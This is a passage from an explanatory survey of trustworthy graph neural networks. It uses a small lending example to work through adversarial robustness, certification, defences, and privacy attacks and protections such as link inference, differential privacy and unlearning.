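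The main objection to the selection is that what researchers can compute gradually replaces what the guidelines require. This has happened with well-being, where researchers measure prediction speed instead of effects on society. It has also happened with accountability. The only paper that Zhang and colleagues list as representative of it is a standard procedure for comparing the performance of GNNs, which is useful, but D could not use it to challenge a refusal.

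The name "trustworthy" makes the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues call a GNN trustworthy if its developers had the key aspects in mind, which a lender could claim about almost any model. They also define trustworthy GNNs as competent ones that incorporate the aspects, which is stricter but still doesn't set a required level for them. A lender could satisfy either definition and have nobody to answer D's complaint. The surveys could have avoided much of this objection by calling their subject robust, private, fair and explainable graph learning.

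Surveys that choose well-studied aspects may also prolong the neglect of the others. New researchers look for problems that already have datasets and metrics, and those are the problems the surveys cover. This effect is a plausible guess, as none of the surveys measures it.

*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), a general survey, includes the principles that graph researchers left out. It has six requirements and treats data governance, sustainability and societal well-being as "overarching aspects" that support all six. But nothing specific counts as meeting an overarching aspect, so a lender can't be found to fail one.

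### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Two later surveys rearrange the list more than they lengthen it. Xia and colleagues group privacy and fairness in a chapter called "Responsible Graph Learning". They give explainability its own chapter but not robustness, which they mention as a concern in their introduction. *Trustworthy GNNs with LLMs* (2025) reviews graph models that work together with large language models, and concentrates on reasoning, privacy, robustness and reliability. It reports that language models make GNNs much better at handling erroneous information but have so far done little for privacy methods such as differential privacy.

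Researchers are also building graph foundation models, which learn from many graphs and then adapt to new ones. *Graph Foundation Models* (2025), a survey, treats their trustworthiness mostly as future work. It calls for research on how they respond to attacks, missing or noisy data and changes in graph structure, and on whether their decisions are fair. It also calls for mathematical guarantees of robustness before anyone relies on them in healthcare, finance or cybersecurity. These topics were already on the 2022 lists. Since that survey, researchers have started broader testing, as in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026).

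Foundation models make data governance, one of the neglected requirements, more pressing. A lender that trains a model on its own records knows whose payments went into it, but a lender that adapts somebody else's foundation model may not know which graphs the model was trained on, whether the people in them agreed, or how accurate the records were. Testing the finished model's predictions would reveal very little of this.

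## Robustness when the input is a graph

Graph researchers have defined robustness more precisely than any of the other principles. They test whether a prediction stays the same when somebody changes the graph within a stated limit. To run this test on D's refusal, the lender has to decide which changes to allow and how many, whether they happen before or after training, and whether they target one applicant or all of them.

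### The allowed changes

A perturbation can add or delete edges, change features, or insert new nodes with their own edges. Most research concerns changes to edges. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, examined seven well-known defences, and the designers of only one had also discussed changes to features.

The budget, Δ, is the largest number of edits the attacker may make. It can be a fixed number, a share of all the graph's edges, or a share of the target's own edges. In one setting, Mujkanovic and colleagues allowed edits of up to 200% of the target's edges, so an attacker could remove every edge the target had and add as many new ones.

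A limit on one kind of change does not limit the others. No single edge edit gets D approved, but one new applicant with a score of 1 and a link to D raises D's output to (1.5 + 1)/5 = 0.5, which is enough for approval. A budget that covers several kinds of change must also set how much each kind counts. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) defines a budget that adds feature changes to edge changes. A lender using it would have to decide how large a change in credit score counts the same as adding or removing one payment link.

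An evasion attack changes the graph after training, and a poisoning attack changes it before training. The lending model isn't trained, so only evasion applies to it, but a GNN trained on last year's loans would be vulnerable to both.

### The worst case

Let Φ(*G*) be the set of all graphs within Δ edge edits of the real graph *G*, including *G* itself. Let *f(G')* be the model's predictions on an edited graph *G'*, with *v* one of the *n* nodes and *y* its correct answer. If the attacker targets one node at a time, the worst-case error is

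$$R_{\text{local}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G')_v \neq y_v\big]$$

If the attacker wants as many errors as possible at once, the maximum moves outside the sum:

$$R_{\text{global}} = \max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v} \mathbf{1}\big[f(G')_v \neq y_v\big]$$

The local version finds a separate worst-case graph for each node, while the global version uses one edited graph for all nodes. In poisoning, the model's weights also change with *G'*, because the model trains on the attacker's graph.

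Suppose again that A, B, C and D would repay and E and F would default. The lending model starts with one error, D. Adding the edge A–E raises E's output to exactly 0.5, and adding A–F does the same for F. With a budget of one edit, the local worst case is three errors in six. The global worst case is two in six, because one edit can't add both edges. If a lender reports "worst-case error for one edit" without naming the version, readers can't tell which of the two figures it means.

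### How many edits each decision survives

D's output depends only on D's score and on which of the other five applicants D has links with. Five single edits can therefore affect it:

| Edit | D's output |
|---|---|
| Add A–D | 0.48 |
| Add B–D | 0.46 |
| Delete D–F | 0.433 |
| Delete D–E | 0.40 |
| Delete C–D | 0.367 |

None of these scores reaches 0.5, so the list is a certificate, meaning a proof that D's refusal withstands any single edge edit. However, seven of the ten possible pairs of edits to D's links get D approved. For example, adding A–D and B–D gives 3.2/6, or 0.533, and adding A–D while deleting D–F gives 0.55.

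The same check for everyone gives very different results:

| Applicant | Links | Output | Edits survived | A smallest change that reverses the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.70 | 2 | Delete A–B, add A–E and A–F (0.45) |
| B | 2 | 0.70 | 1 | Delete A–B, add B–F (0.467) |
| C | 3 | 0.675 | 2 | Delete A–C and B–C, add C–F (0.40) |
| D | 3 | 0.375 | 1 | Add A–D, delete D–F (0.55) |
| E | 2 | 0.367 | 0 | Add A–E (0.50) |
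| F | 2 | 0.367 | 0 | Add A–F (0.50) |

D and E have almost the same output, but a new link makes up a quarter of E's average and only a fifth of D's. Several of these results also depend on the exact cutoff, since four of the six counts of edits survived would change if the lender required more than 0.5 instead of at least 0.5.

### Why a small change is hard to define

People can check an altered photograph by eye, but not an altered graph with thousands of nodes, so researchers count the edits and assume that a few won't change the correct answer. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* and found that it often fails.

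Most nodes in real graphs have only a few links, so two or three edits can replace a node's whole neighbourhood. A limit on the total number of edits doesn't prevent this. On the citation network Cora, which has 5,278 edges, a 5% limit allows 263 edits, and the attacker may make them anywhere. Some researchers also require the attacker to preserve an overall property of the graph, such as how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. But an attacker could rewire the entire graph without changing those counts by repeatedly swapping the endpoints of two edges.

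The other reason is that a node's edges are evidence about its class, so editing them can change the correct answer. To measure how often this happens, Gosch and colleagues generated artificial graphs with two classes of nodes, about four edges per node and known probabilities for every edge and feature. This let them calculate a node's most likely class before and after they linked it to members of the other class. The table shows how often the most likely class changed, for three levels of how informative the features were.

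| Budget | Weak features | Fairly strong features | Very strong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 edit | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 edits | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 edits | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 edits | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| The node's number of links, plus 2 | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

When the features were weak, the best possible classifier labelled 68.4% of nodes correctly from the features alone and 91.7% from the features and edges together. In such a graph, a model that kept its prediction through three edits would be wrong about nearly half the edited nodes.

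Gosch and colleagues therefore compare the model *f* with a reference classifier *g*, whose labels are treated as correct. Both must give the same label on the original graph. An edited graph is an adversarial example, the usual kind of failure, if only *f*'s label changes, and an over-robust example if only *g*'s does. All the GNNs they tested were over-robust. In one setting, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness was over-robustness. Combining the GCN with label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, reduced this to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

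A model that ignores the edges gets a perfect score on any test that edits edges. The lender could achieve this by going back to using only each applicant's own score. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much the edges help predict repayment, which a robustness score doesn't measure.

These percentages come from artificial graphs, since nobody knows the true probabilities behind a real one. Gosch and colleagues found only suggestive evidence in a real citation network, where half of the papers with a single link kept their predicted topic through more than ten edits. They also found that over-robustness rarely changes which model ranks best, as long as the attack is strong. The usual tests can therefore still rank models even when they overstate how robust those models are.

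Their method leaves a problem for lenders because the reference classifier bases its decision on the graph, and so treats a real link and a forged one alike. If D has started a business with A and B, the new payments may be good evidence that D will repay, but they are worthless as evidence if D paid A and B a pound each to create the links. The edit and the output of 0.533 are the same in both cases. A specification has to state which changes should not affect the decision, and these can't be identified by counting edges.

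### Certificates by random voting

The lender could certify D's refusal by hand because only five possible links matter. For a trained GNN with several layers on a large graph, nobody can list all the combinations. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, adapted a method called randomised smoothing, which works for any GNN because it needs only the model's outputs:

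1. Make a random copy of the graph. Delete each existing edge with one probability and add each missing edge with another, much smaller one.
2. Run the model on the copy and record its prediction for the node.
3. Repeat many times (a million, in their experiments) and take the majority vote as the new prediction.
4. Calculate a lower limit on the winner's true share of the vote, with 99% confidence.
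5. Work out the lowest share the winner could have if an attacker had edited the graph first. If this is still above one half, the prediction is certified.

Step 5 works because the original graph and the edited one can produce some of the same random copies. Suppose the lender deletes each edge with probability 0.4 and adds none. D is approved only in the 16% of copies where D keeps no links or only the link to C, so the vote is 84% for refusal.

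Suppose an attacker deletes one edge. Random deletion has already removed that edge from 40% of the copies of the original graph, and those copies look exactly like copies of the attacked graph. Approvals make up 16% of all the original graph's copies. Even if they all fell within that 40%, approvals could make up at most 16/40, or 40%, of the attacked graph's vote. At least 60% would still be refusals, so D's refusal is certified against any single deletion.

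The method gives weaker guarantees against added edges. If the attacker adds an edge, it is deleted in only 40% of copies. The model predicts refusal in 84% of those, which guarantees refusal only 33.6% of the whole vote. The other copies contain the new edge, and the method has to assume that all of them vote against refusal. It therefore can't certify the prediction against even one added edge, although the hand check proved that the original model withstands one. The method is less precise than the hand check because it makes no assumption about how the model works.

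The certificate also covers only the voting model, which may decide differently from the original. If the lender deleted each edge with probability 0.8, D would have no links in most copies, and 64% of the votes would be for approval because of D's own score of 0.6.

The same principle applies when copies can gain edges as well as lose them, but the sum has more terms. Bojchevski and colleagues group the possible copies by how much more likely they are under the original graph than under the edited one. They then assume the worst case, in which the winning class's votes come from the copies whose probability falls by the largest factor after the edit. The number of groups depends only on the number of edits, not on the size of the graph, so the calculation is quick. Certifying all the test nodes in one citation network took less than 25 minutes.

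Their main improvement was to use separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges, where earlier methods used one for both. Adding each missing edge with a probability of just 1% would give every paper in that network about 28 random links, far outnumbering the six real links the average paper has.

The radii they report in figures are for features, such as whether a paper contains a certain word. Each number is the largest certified change, averaged over the nodes, for a GCN:

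| Chance of adding a feature | Chance of deleting one | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

These numbers do not apply to edges, which were harder to certify. Added edges were the hardest, which is a problem because attackers can usually add an edge more easily than remove one. Bojchevski and colleagues partly address this by noting that if the attacker has already added edges to the graph the lender sees, the honest graph is that graph with some edges deleted, so a certificate against deletions would cover it too. They still concluded that none of the models they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the edges.

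### Whether defences work

Most defences come without a proof of robustness. They follow a plausible rule, such as ignoring edges between very different nodes, and their designers show that it stops some known attacks. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) warns that a new attack may get round such a defence, because the model's underlying robustness is not guaranteed.

Mujkanovic and colleagues had already shown how often this happens. Before running any experiments, they sorted 49 published defences into types and picked seven, mostly the best-known of each type. They then designed an attack for each defence with full knowledge of how it worked, whereas researchers had usually tested such defences with attacks built for an ordinary GCN. For example, an attacker can use only edges that the rule about different nodes lets through. Finding a first working attack took about half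 an hour for that defence and three days for another.

When the attacker knew about the defence, measured robustness fell by 40% on average. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. The accuracy of one fell below 24% after changes to only 2% of the edges. Two kept some advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. The experiments used mainly two small citation networks, and which defences remained robust depended partly on the network, so the average drop may differ elsewhere. Still, a lender has little reason to trust a robustness figure measured against an attacker who did not know about the defence.

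Attacks have improved since. Most estimate the effect of adding or deleting an edge from the effect of a tiny change. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) instead searches through combinations of whole edits, keeping the most harmful and recombining them. This search lowered accuracy by about 11% more, on average, than the best earlier attack. A model may therefore have passed the older tests only because the attacks were weak. The search also reduced the share of nodes that a certificate can cover. The remaining certificates are still valid, but the lender would have fewer of them.

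Results look more encouraging in the largest recent comparison, in which Ngo and colleagues ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks and eight defences. On three citation networks, a single edit made an undefended GCN misclassify between 23% and 36% of the target nodes under most attacks. With GNNGuard, a defence that filters out edges between dissimilar nodes, the misclassification rate averaged about 5%.

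GNNGuard was also one of the seven defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues had weakened. The two results are compatible because Ngo and colleagues left out attacks built to defeat a particular defence, reasoning that in practice neither side knows the other's method. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger attacking a bank, but less so for an applicant who has read the explanation of the model that the transparency requirements oblige the lender to give. On one network, GNNGuard got a perfect score because it deleted every edge, so no attack on the edges could succeed. The lender would get the same uninformative score by ignoring payments.

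Ngo and colleagues also found that the choice of targets can distort results. Nodes with many links were hard to attack even without a defence, with error rates between 5% and 28%, while nodes with few links were easy targets. Earlier studies mostly ignored the number of links when choosing targets, and so exaggerated the power of the attacks and the weakness of the models. A lender should therefore report robustness separately by number of links, as it should with error rates.

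These tests also scale poorly. On a graph of about 169,000 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours. A bank with millions of customers could not run most of them on its full graph.

Better features may help protect against poisoning. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested 24 models that used features language models generated from each node's text. These models lost less accuracy to poisoning than one with simpler text features, especially when the attacker changed a lot of the data. This fits the pattern in the artificial graphs, where stronger features made the edges matter less. But the attackers again did not know the model, and attacking the text and edges together did more damage than attacking either alone.

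### What an edit costs

Counting edits treats them all as equally easy. D can hide a payment by using cash, but needs A's cooperation to create a link to A. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026), in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?*, replace the number of edits with a price. They study fraud detectors that use several relations at once, such as reviews by the same user and reviews of the same product. For each relation *r*, the attacker adds *b* links at a cost of *c*⁺ each and deletes *k* links at a cost of *c*⁻ each, within a total budget *B*:

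$$\sum_r \big(c_r^+ b_r + c_r^- k_r\big) \le B$$

Suppose that D needs 1 unit of effort to hide a link and 5 to create one. The easiest way for D to get approved is to hide D–E and D–F, which takes 2 units. If the lender makes links harder to create, so that each takes 10 units, D can still get approved with 2. If the lender instead makes links harder to hide, the effort D needs rises, but only up to 10, because D could then create two links at 5 units each. A theorem in the paper uses the same reasoning to show that making a relation harder to manipulate helps only if every attack requiring the least effort uses that relation.

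Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim call it a trust trap when a graph model beats a model without the graph on unmanipulated data but does no better, or worse, under attack. They measure performance by the chance that the model ranks a random fraudulent case above a random legitimate one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On a set of Yelp reviews, a graph network scored 0.915 and a network without the graph scored 0.836. When links between reviews by the same user were easy to manipulate, the graph network dropped to 0.043, far worse than guessing, while the network without the graph stayed at 0.836. Across six graphs, the graph models fell below their graph-free versions in 58 of 90 settings.

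A relation is more dangerous the more heavily the model relies on it, and less dangerous the harder its links are to edit and the more links a node already has. For a simple linear model, this rule picked the best relation to protect in 15 of 16 cases. For a more complex model based on decision trees, it was right on only two of five graphs, so the lender could not rely on it for every kind of model.

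Nodes with no links are the most vulnerable, because a single new link becomes their entire neighbourhood. If an applicant H has a score of 0.2 and no links, one link to A raises H's output to 0.55. The paper's remedy is a gate, which uses a relation only for nodes that have at least a certain number of links. With a gate of three, H would need three links before the relation affected its output. However, honest newcomers with too few links would also lose any benefit from the links they have. On real graphs, the gate helped with only 2 of the 17 relations tested.

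All the prices in the study are assumptions, since nobody measured what it costs a fraudster to open an account or borrow an old one. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim conclude that without such information the safe choice is to ignore the graph, and their selection method did so in 82% of cases. This weakens the case for graph learning, at least where people can profit from cheating. A lender that wants to use payment links should first find out how easily applicants can create and hide them, and its fraud investigators are better suited to that work than its programmers.

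### What the guidelines ask for beyond this

Taken together, the guidelines' definitions of robustness also include accuracy, reproducibility, a fallback plan, a way to override the system, and steady performance in changing circumstances. Graph research covers resistance to attacks well but the other requirements unevenly.

Certificates do not show whether a decision is correct. D would repay the loan, so refusing D is a mistake, even though the refusal is certified as stable. A lender should report how many decisions are both correct and certified. With a budget of one edit, three of the six decisions are both, namely those for A, B and C.

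Researchers have begun to test models under changing circumstances, including random errors and shifts in the data. A worst-case certificate also covers random errors, as long as their number stays within the budget. It does not protect against a shift such as a recession that changes thousands of payments at once.

None of these studies tests reproducibility, fallback or override. Randomised smoothing makes reproducibility harder, since a close vote can go the other way on a new set of random copies. To repeat a decision exactly, the lender would have to store the random numbers along with the edges.

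A fallback can also create a new weakness. If the system uses each applicant's own score when payment records are unavailable, D gets the loan. D could therefore interrupt the payment records instead of forging or hiding a particular link. Tests of the fallback that cover only accidental failures would miss this attack.

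## Privacy when records are connected

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect what a lender publishes, but in a graph one person's record also affects other people's results. If the lender removes D from the lending graph, C's output rises from 0.675 to 0.70, and the outputs of E and F each fall from 0.367 to 0.25. A privacy requirement for this model has to state whether "one record" means D's credit score, one of D's payment links, or D with all three links. The choice determines what the lender can promise D and how much noise it must add.

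### What a model's outputs reveal

Links are easy to infer because message passing makes neighbours' outputs alike. The six applicants form 15 possible pairs. If an attacker who knows only the six outputs sorts the pairs from most to least similar, the seven linked pairs come first. The attacker would have trouble knowing where to stop, though, because the outputs of the seventh pair, C–D, differ by 0.30, while those of the unlinked pairs C–E and C–F differ by 0.308.

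*Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) tests this idea on eight real datasets. The attacker can get a trained GNN's predictions for any node but can't inspect the model. The simplest attack measures the distance between two nodes' predictions. Others also use one or more of the nodes' features, some of the true links, and a different graph to train on. An attack's score is the chance that it ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Several attacks scored above 0.95. On the citation network Citeseer, an attacker with all three kinds of background knowledge reached 0.977, and one with only the features reached 0.878. Linked papers tend to resemble each other, so the model is probably responsible for only part of that success.

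These scores also make mass surveillance look easier than it is. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025), for example, tests link attacks on 500 linked and 500 unlinked pairs, but in a real graph nearly all pairs are unlinked. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers, each linked to ten others, and an attack correctly classifies 95% of linked pairs and 95% of unlinked pairs. It would find 47,500 of the 50,000 links and wrongly flag about 2.5 million other pairs. But an attacker who already suspects that D pays F would still learn a lot from the result.

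Attackers can also infer attributes, as A did when she worked out C's credit score from her own output. *Auditing Privacy Risks in LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2026) includes a cruder attack that uses no model and predicts a person's label by majority vote among the neighbours' labels. Two of D's three neighbours would default, so the attack would label D a defaulter. D would in fact repay, but the false label could harm D as much as a true one.

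Membership inference means finding out whether someone was in the training data. Dai and colleagues give the example of a network of COVID-19 patients, where being in the data reveals an illness. In *GAP*, Sajadmanesh, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2022) ran a membership attack on three graphs. They trained a copy of the target model on 1,000 nodes per class, so they knew which nodes were in the copy's training set. They then trained a second network to recognise members from the copy's predictions, since models tend to be more confident about nodes they have trained on. Against an unprotected GNN, the attack scored 0.82 on a Facebook friendship graph, 0.67 on Amazon products and 0.55 on Reddit posts.

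Such figures depend on the graph the attacker can use. *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) criticises earlier tests for treating the graph as fixed, without accounting for how the training graph was built or which edges are available when the model makes a prediction. A lender that reports a membership test should state both.

### Which record to protect

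Differential privacy compares neighbouring datasets, which differ in one protected unit. For graphs, researchers have proposed several units:

| Protected unit | Neighbouring datasets differ in | What the guarantee means for D |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | One person's features | Outsiders learn little about D's credit score from the output |
| Edge | One link | Outsiders learn little about whether D pays F |
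| Node | One person, with features, label and all links | Outsiders learn little about whether D was in the data at all |
| Whole graph | One graph in a collection | Nothing useful, since the lender has only one graph |

The last unit suits collections of separate graphs, such as one brain scan per patient, where each graph is an ordinary record. The lender has to choose among the other units.

Edge-level privacy is much weaker than node-level privacy for people with many links. If the lender limits the effect of each link to a factor of 2, the limit for someone with 100 links is 2¹⁰⁰, because the factors multiply. A limit that large doesn't protect the whole pattern of that person's payments. Edge-level privacy doesn't cover credit scores either. Sajadmanesh and colleagues recommend it only where the information about each node is public or not sensitive, which rules out lending.

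Some units of privacy fall in between. In *Differentially Private Decoupled Graph Convolutions for Multigranular Topology Protection*, Chien, Chen and colleagues (2023) protect a person's features and label together with up to *k* of their links. A lender could use a small *k* if it considered credit scores more sensitive than payment links. Another compromise, fixed-graph privacy, protects everything attached to a person's links but not the links themselves. It would hide how much D pays F, but not that D pays F. *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (Bobocea and Smith, 2026) describes how this can fail. An attacker asks a model which pairs of users are likely to communicate, and the model ranks the pairs from its training data highest, even if every message had the same content.

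Even node-level privacy does not prevent inferences from general patterns. If homophily makes D predictable from E and F, an outsider can draw the same conclusion about D from a graph that never included D.

### How much noise each guarantee needs

Suppose the lender publishes the sum of the neighbours' features for each applicant. It first clips any feature vector longer than 1 to length 1 and allows each person at most *K* links. The noise it adds must be proportional to the sensitivity, which is the largest total change that removing one protected unit can cause. Each applicant's sum is one row of the output, and the total change is the square root of the sum of the squared row changes.

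Removing an undirected edge between *u* and *v* changes two rows. The row for *u* loses *v*'s features, and the row for *v* loses *u*'s. Removing a person *r* changes the rows of all *r*'s neighbours, and each loses *r*'s features:

$$\Delta_{\text{edge}} = \sqrt{\lVert x_u\rVert^2 + \lVert x_v\rVert^2} \le \sqrt{2} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{node}} = \sqrt{\sum_{v \in N(r)} \lVert x_r\rVert^2} \le \sqrt{K}$$

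With *K* = 100, node-level sensitivity is 10 and edge-level sensitivity is about 1.41, so node-level privacy needs about seven times as much noise.

In the lending graph, removing D lowers the sums of C, E and F by 0.6 each. The total change is 0.6 × √3, or about 1.04, within the limit of √3 for three links. Deleting only the link D–E lowers D's sum by 0.3 and E's by 0.6, a total change of about 0.67.

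The node-level calculation leaves out *r*'s own row. That row is a sum of up to 100 vectors, so including it would raise the sensitivity from 10 to about 100. Chien and colleagues justify leaving it out by arguing that people who ask for their own prediction must have access to their own data. The guarantee then protects everyone else's data from the person asking. C may receive a result based on C's own score, but the result should reveal little about D's.

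These sensitivities depend on each paper's conventions. *PriDyG* (Xia, Liu and Xiong, 2026) uses √2 for an edge, but Sajadmanesh and colleagues treat edges as directed, so removing one changes only one row and the sensitivity is 1. Chien and colleagues replace a person with a different one instead of removing them. A neighbour's row can then lose one vector and gain its opposite, a change of up to 2, so the node-level sensitivity doubles to 2√*K*. Two lenders could therefore both advertise "node-level privacy with ε = 8" and be offering different guarantees.

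Enforcing the limit of *K* links can break the guarantee. Suppose the lender allows two links per person, goes through the edges in alphabetical order and keeps each one if both people still have room. It drops only C–D. If A had never applied, C would have had room for C–D, and D would then have had no room for D–F. A's presence therefore decides whether the lender uses the link between D and F, neither of whom is linked to A. In a large graph, one person can set off a long chain of such changes, which the formula above doesn't count.

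Bobocea and Smith avoid this problem by adding up the links' contributions in a way that limits each person's effect even when the graph exceeds the cap. They describe this as the first practical training method with full node-level privacy for examples attached to edges, such as messages between two people. On two text-classification tasks, it was about as accurate as training with fixed-graph privacy but much slower. Training a small neural network on 50,000 Reddit links took about five hours instead of nine minutes. The method does not train a message-passing network, so a lender that uses a GNN can't simply adopt it.

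### Training a network with several layers

Each extra layer of a graph neural network spreads a person's data further through the graph. With 100 links per person, each layer can multiply the number of people affected by up to 100. Noise large enough to hide all these effects at once would leave the model little useful information to learn from.

The GAP method that Sajadmanesh and colleagues propose adds noise after every round instead:

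1. An encoder network compresses each person's features without using the links.
2. The model sums the neighbours' compressed features, adds random noise and rescales each result to length 1. It repeats this for each layer.
3. The model stores the noisy sums, and a classifier learns from them without looking at the links again.

Rescaling means that every round starts with vectors of length 1, so the sensitivity is the same each time. The privacy costs of the rounds then add up, which is much better than multiplying by 100. For edge-level privacy with *L* layers, sensitivity Δ and noise of standard deviation σ, the guarantee is

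$$\varepsilon = \frac{L\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\Delta\sqrt{2L\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sigma}$$

The lender must double σ to keep ε the same with four layers as with one. Storing the sums also avoids much additional privacy loss, because training takes hundreds of steps and each would otherwise use the links again. Predictions about people in the stored graph add no privacy loss.

For the lending graph, one layer with ε = 4 and δ = 0.01 needs noise with a standard deviation of about 1.27. The scores of D's neighbours add up to only 0.9, so the noise would obscure their sum. For a person with 100 neighbours and an average score of 0.5, the sum would be 50 and the same noise would hardly matter. GAP uses sums because an average like the lender's would also reveal how many links each person has, and hiding that number requires more noise.

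The researchers tested GAP on the same three graphs, where the tasks were to predict a student's class year, a post's community and a product's category. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Method | Facebook (62 links per node) | Reddit (209) | Amazon (22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP without noise | 80.0 | 99.4 | 91.2 |
| GAP, edge-level, ε = 4 | 76.3 | 98.7 | 83.8 |
| GAP, node-level, ε = 8 | 63.2 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
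| Private network without links, ε = 8 | 50.2 | 81.5 | 73.6 |

Edge-level privacy reduced performance by less than one percentage point on the densely linked Reddit graph and by more than seven on Amazon. Node-level privacy reduced it further on every graph, and on Amazon it removed most of the benefit of using links.

The guarantees are also loose. With ε = 8, they allow one person's data to make an output almost 3,000 times more likely. Sajadmanesh and colleagues respond by citing their membership attack, which scored at most 0.53 against GAP even with ε = 16. That is reassuring about this attack, but a more sophisticated one might score higher. It is also hard for a tester to estimate ε from an attack's score. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a successful attack gives a lower bound on ε when records are sampled independently, which is not the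 case for linked applicants.

Newer methods achieve higher accuracy with a smaller privacy budget (ε). The method in *Learning Privately from Graphs* (Saha, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) randomly drops links each time it gathers a person's neighbourhood for training. If each link is kept with probability 0.25, a three-step path stays intact with probability of about 0.016. With five links per person, someone's data reaches an average of about two people at three steps, instead of 125. In one calculation for three layers, this reduced ε from about 1,000 to below 10. With ε = 2 and one layer, the paper's best model classified 76.7% of Reddit posts correctly, compared with 60.2% for a successor to GAP and 91.3% for the same network without privacy protection. On a graph of scientific papers, GAP's successor was slightly more accurate.

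Their guarantee covers the people in the training graph. It wouldn't stop A from working out C's score if both are new applicants, because the lender would apply the trained weights to their actual links and scores. A lender also needs protection at prediction time, which GAP provides.

GAP performs poorly when the useful information is many steps away in the graph. *Convergent Privacy Framework with Contractive GNN Layers for Multi-hop Aggregations* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on chains of eight nodes in which only the first node had informative features. Without noise, GAP eventually classified every node correctly. With ε = 16 or even 32, it did little better than guessing. The paper's alternative uses layers that shrink the difference between any two inputs. If each layer at least halves the difference, one person's effect fades as it spreads, and the noise never has to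 exceed what the standard calculation requires for three layers. The proof assumes the model releases only its final outputs, whereas GAP's analysis allows for an attacker who knows the intermediate ones.

A lender's graph also changes every day. If each model update reuses all the old links, the privacy loss for those links accumulates. In the simplest accounting, a year of daily updates at ε = 0.1 adds up to ε = 36.5. Xia, Liu and Xiong keep the total constant by adding each new link to the stored noisy sums once and never rereading it. As a result, the model misses some longer paths. The method handles only new links, and it protects only the links, treating the text about each node as public.

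### Adding noise before sharing

All these methods require trusting the lender with the real data, and they protect D from outsiders. Local privacy removes the need for that trust. Each person adds noise to their own data before sending it, so the lender never receives the true values.

Suppose each applicant adds Laplace noise to their credit score, which runs from 0 to 1, and wants any given report to be at most twice as likely under one possible score as under another. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 2, so a single report is nearly useless. Averaging cancels some of the noise, but D's average covers only four people, which leaves a standard deviation of about 1. Reducing that to 0.1 would take about 400 people.

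Links are harder to protect in this way. Each person could report whether they have a link to each other person, truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely otherwise, which again gives a factor of 2. Someone with 10 links among 10,000 people would then report more than 3,000 false ones. Sajadmanesh and colleagues mention an earlier locally private GNN that avoids this problem by letting the server know all the links and hiding only features and labels, which doesn't help people who want to hide their links. A link also has two ends, so adding noise to D's report does little good if F reports the payments accurately. The lender also can't tell whether a strange report is noise or a lie.

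### Removing a person from a trained model

Data protection laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right, with exceptions, to have their data erased. To erase D's data from a graph model, the lender must delete D's row and links, recalculate the results of everyone D's data reached, and remove D's influence from any learned weights. The lending model has no learned weights, so after deleting D's row and links, the lender only needs to recalculate the results for C, E and F.

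Erasing D can itself reveal D's score. Before the deletion, C's output was 0.675, the average of four scores that add up to 2.7. After the deletion it is 0.70, the average of three scores that add up to 2.1. If C knows both outputs and how many scores went into each, C can subtract the totals and get D's score, exactly 0.6. E and F can do the same.

The surest way to remove D's influence on a trained GNN's weights is to retrain it without D, but this is slow on a large graph. One shortcut is to divide the graph into parts beforehand and train a separate model on each, so that only the model for D's part needs retraining. If the lender divided its graph into the two triangles, it would lose just the link C–D. Most real graphs don't divide so neatly, and the models can't use any of the links between parts.

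Other methods adjust the existing weights to approximate retraining. Certified unlearning adds a proof that the approximation is good enough. If *M* is the training procedure, *U* the adjustment and *G*₋ᵣ the graph without person *r*, then for every set *S* of possible weights

$$\Pr[U(M(G), r) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(G_{-r}) \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. It works roughly like this:

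1. During training, the developer adds some randomness to the weights.
2. When D asks for erasure, the developer estimates from the training error's slope and curvature how the weights would move without D, and moves them there. The estimate must include the changes that D's removal causes for C, E and F.
3. The developer calculates the largest possible distance between the new weights and properly retrained ones.
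4. If the randomness is large enough to hide that distance, the guarantee holds. The distances add up over successive requests, and eventually the developer has to retrain.

The third step is feasible for simple models, where the error has a single lowest point. *Unlearning Inversion Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version for a simplified GNN. In deep networks the error has many low points, which makes the distance much harder to bound.

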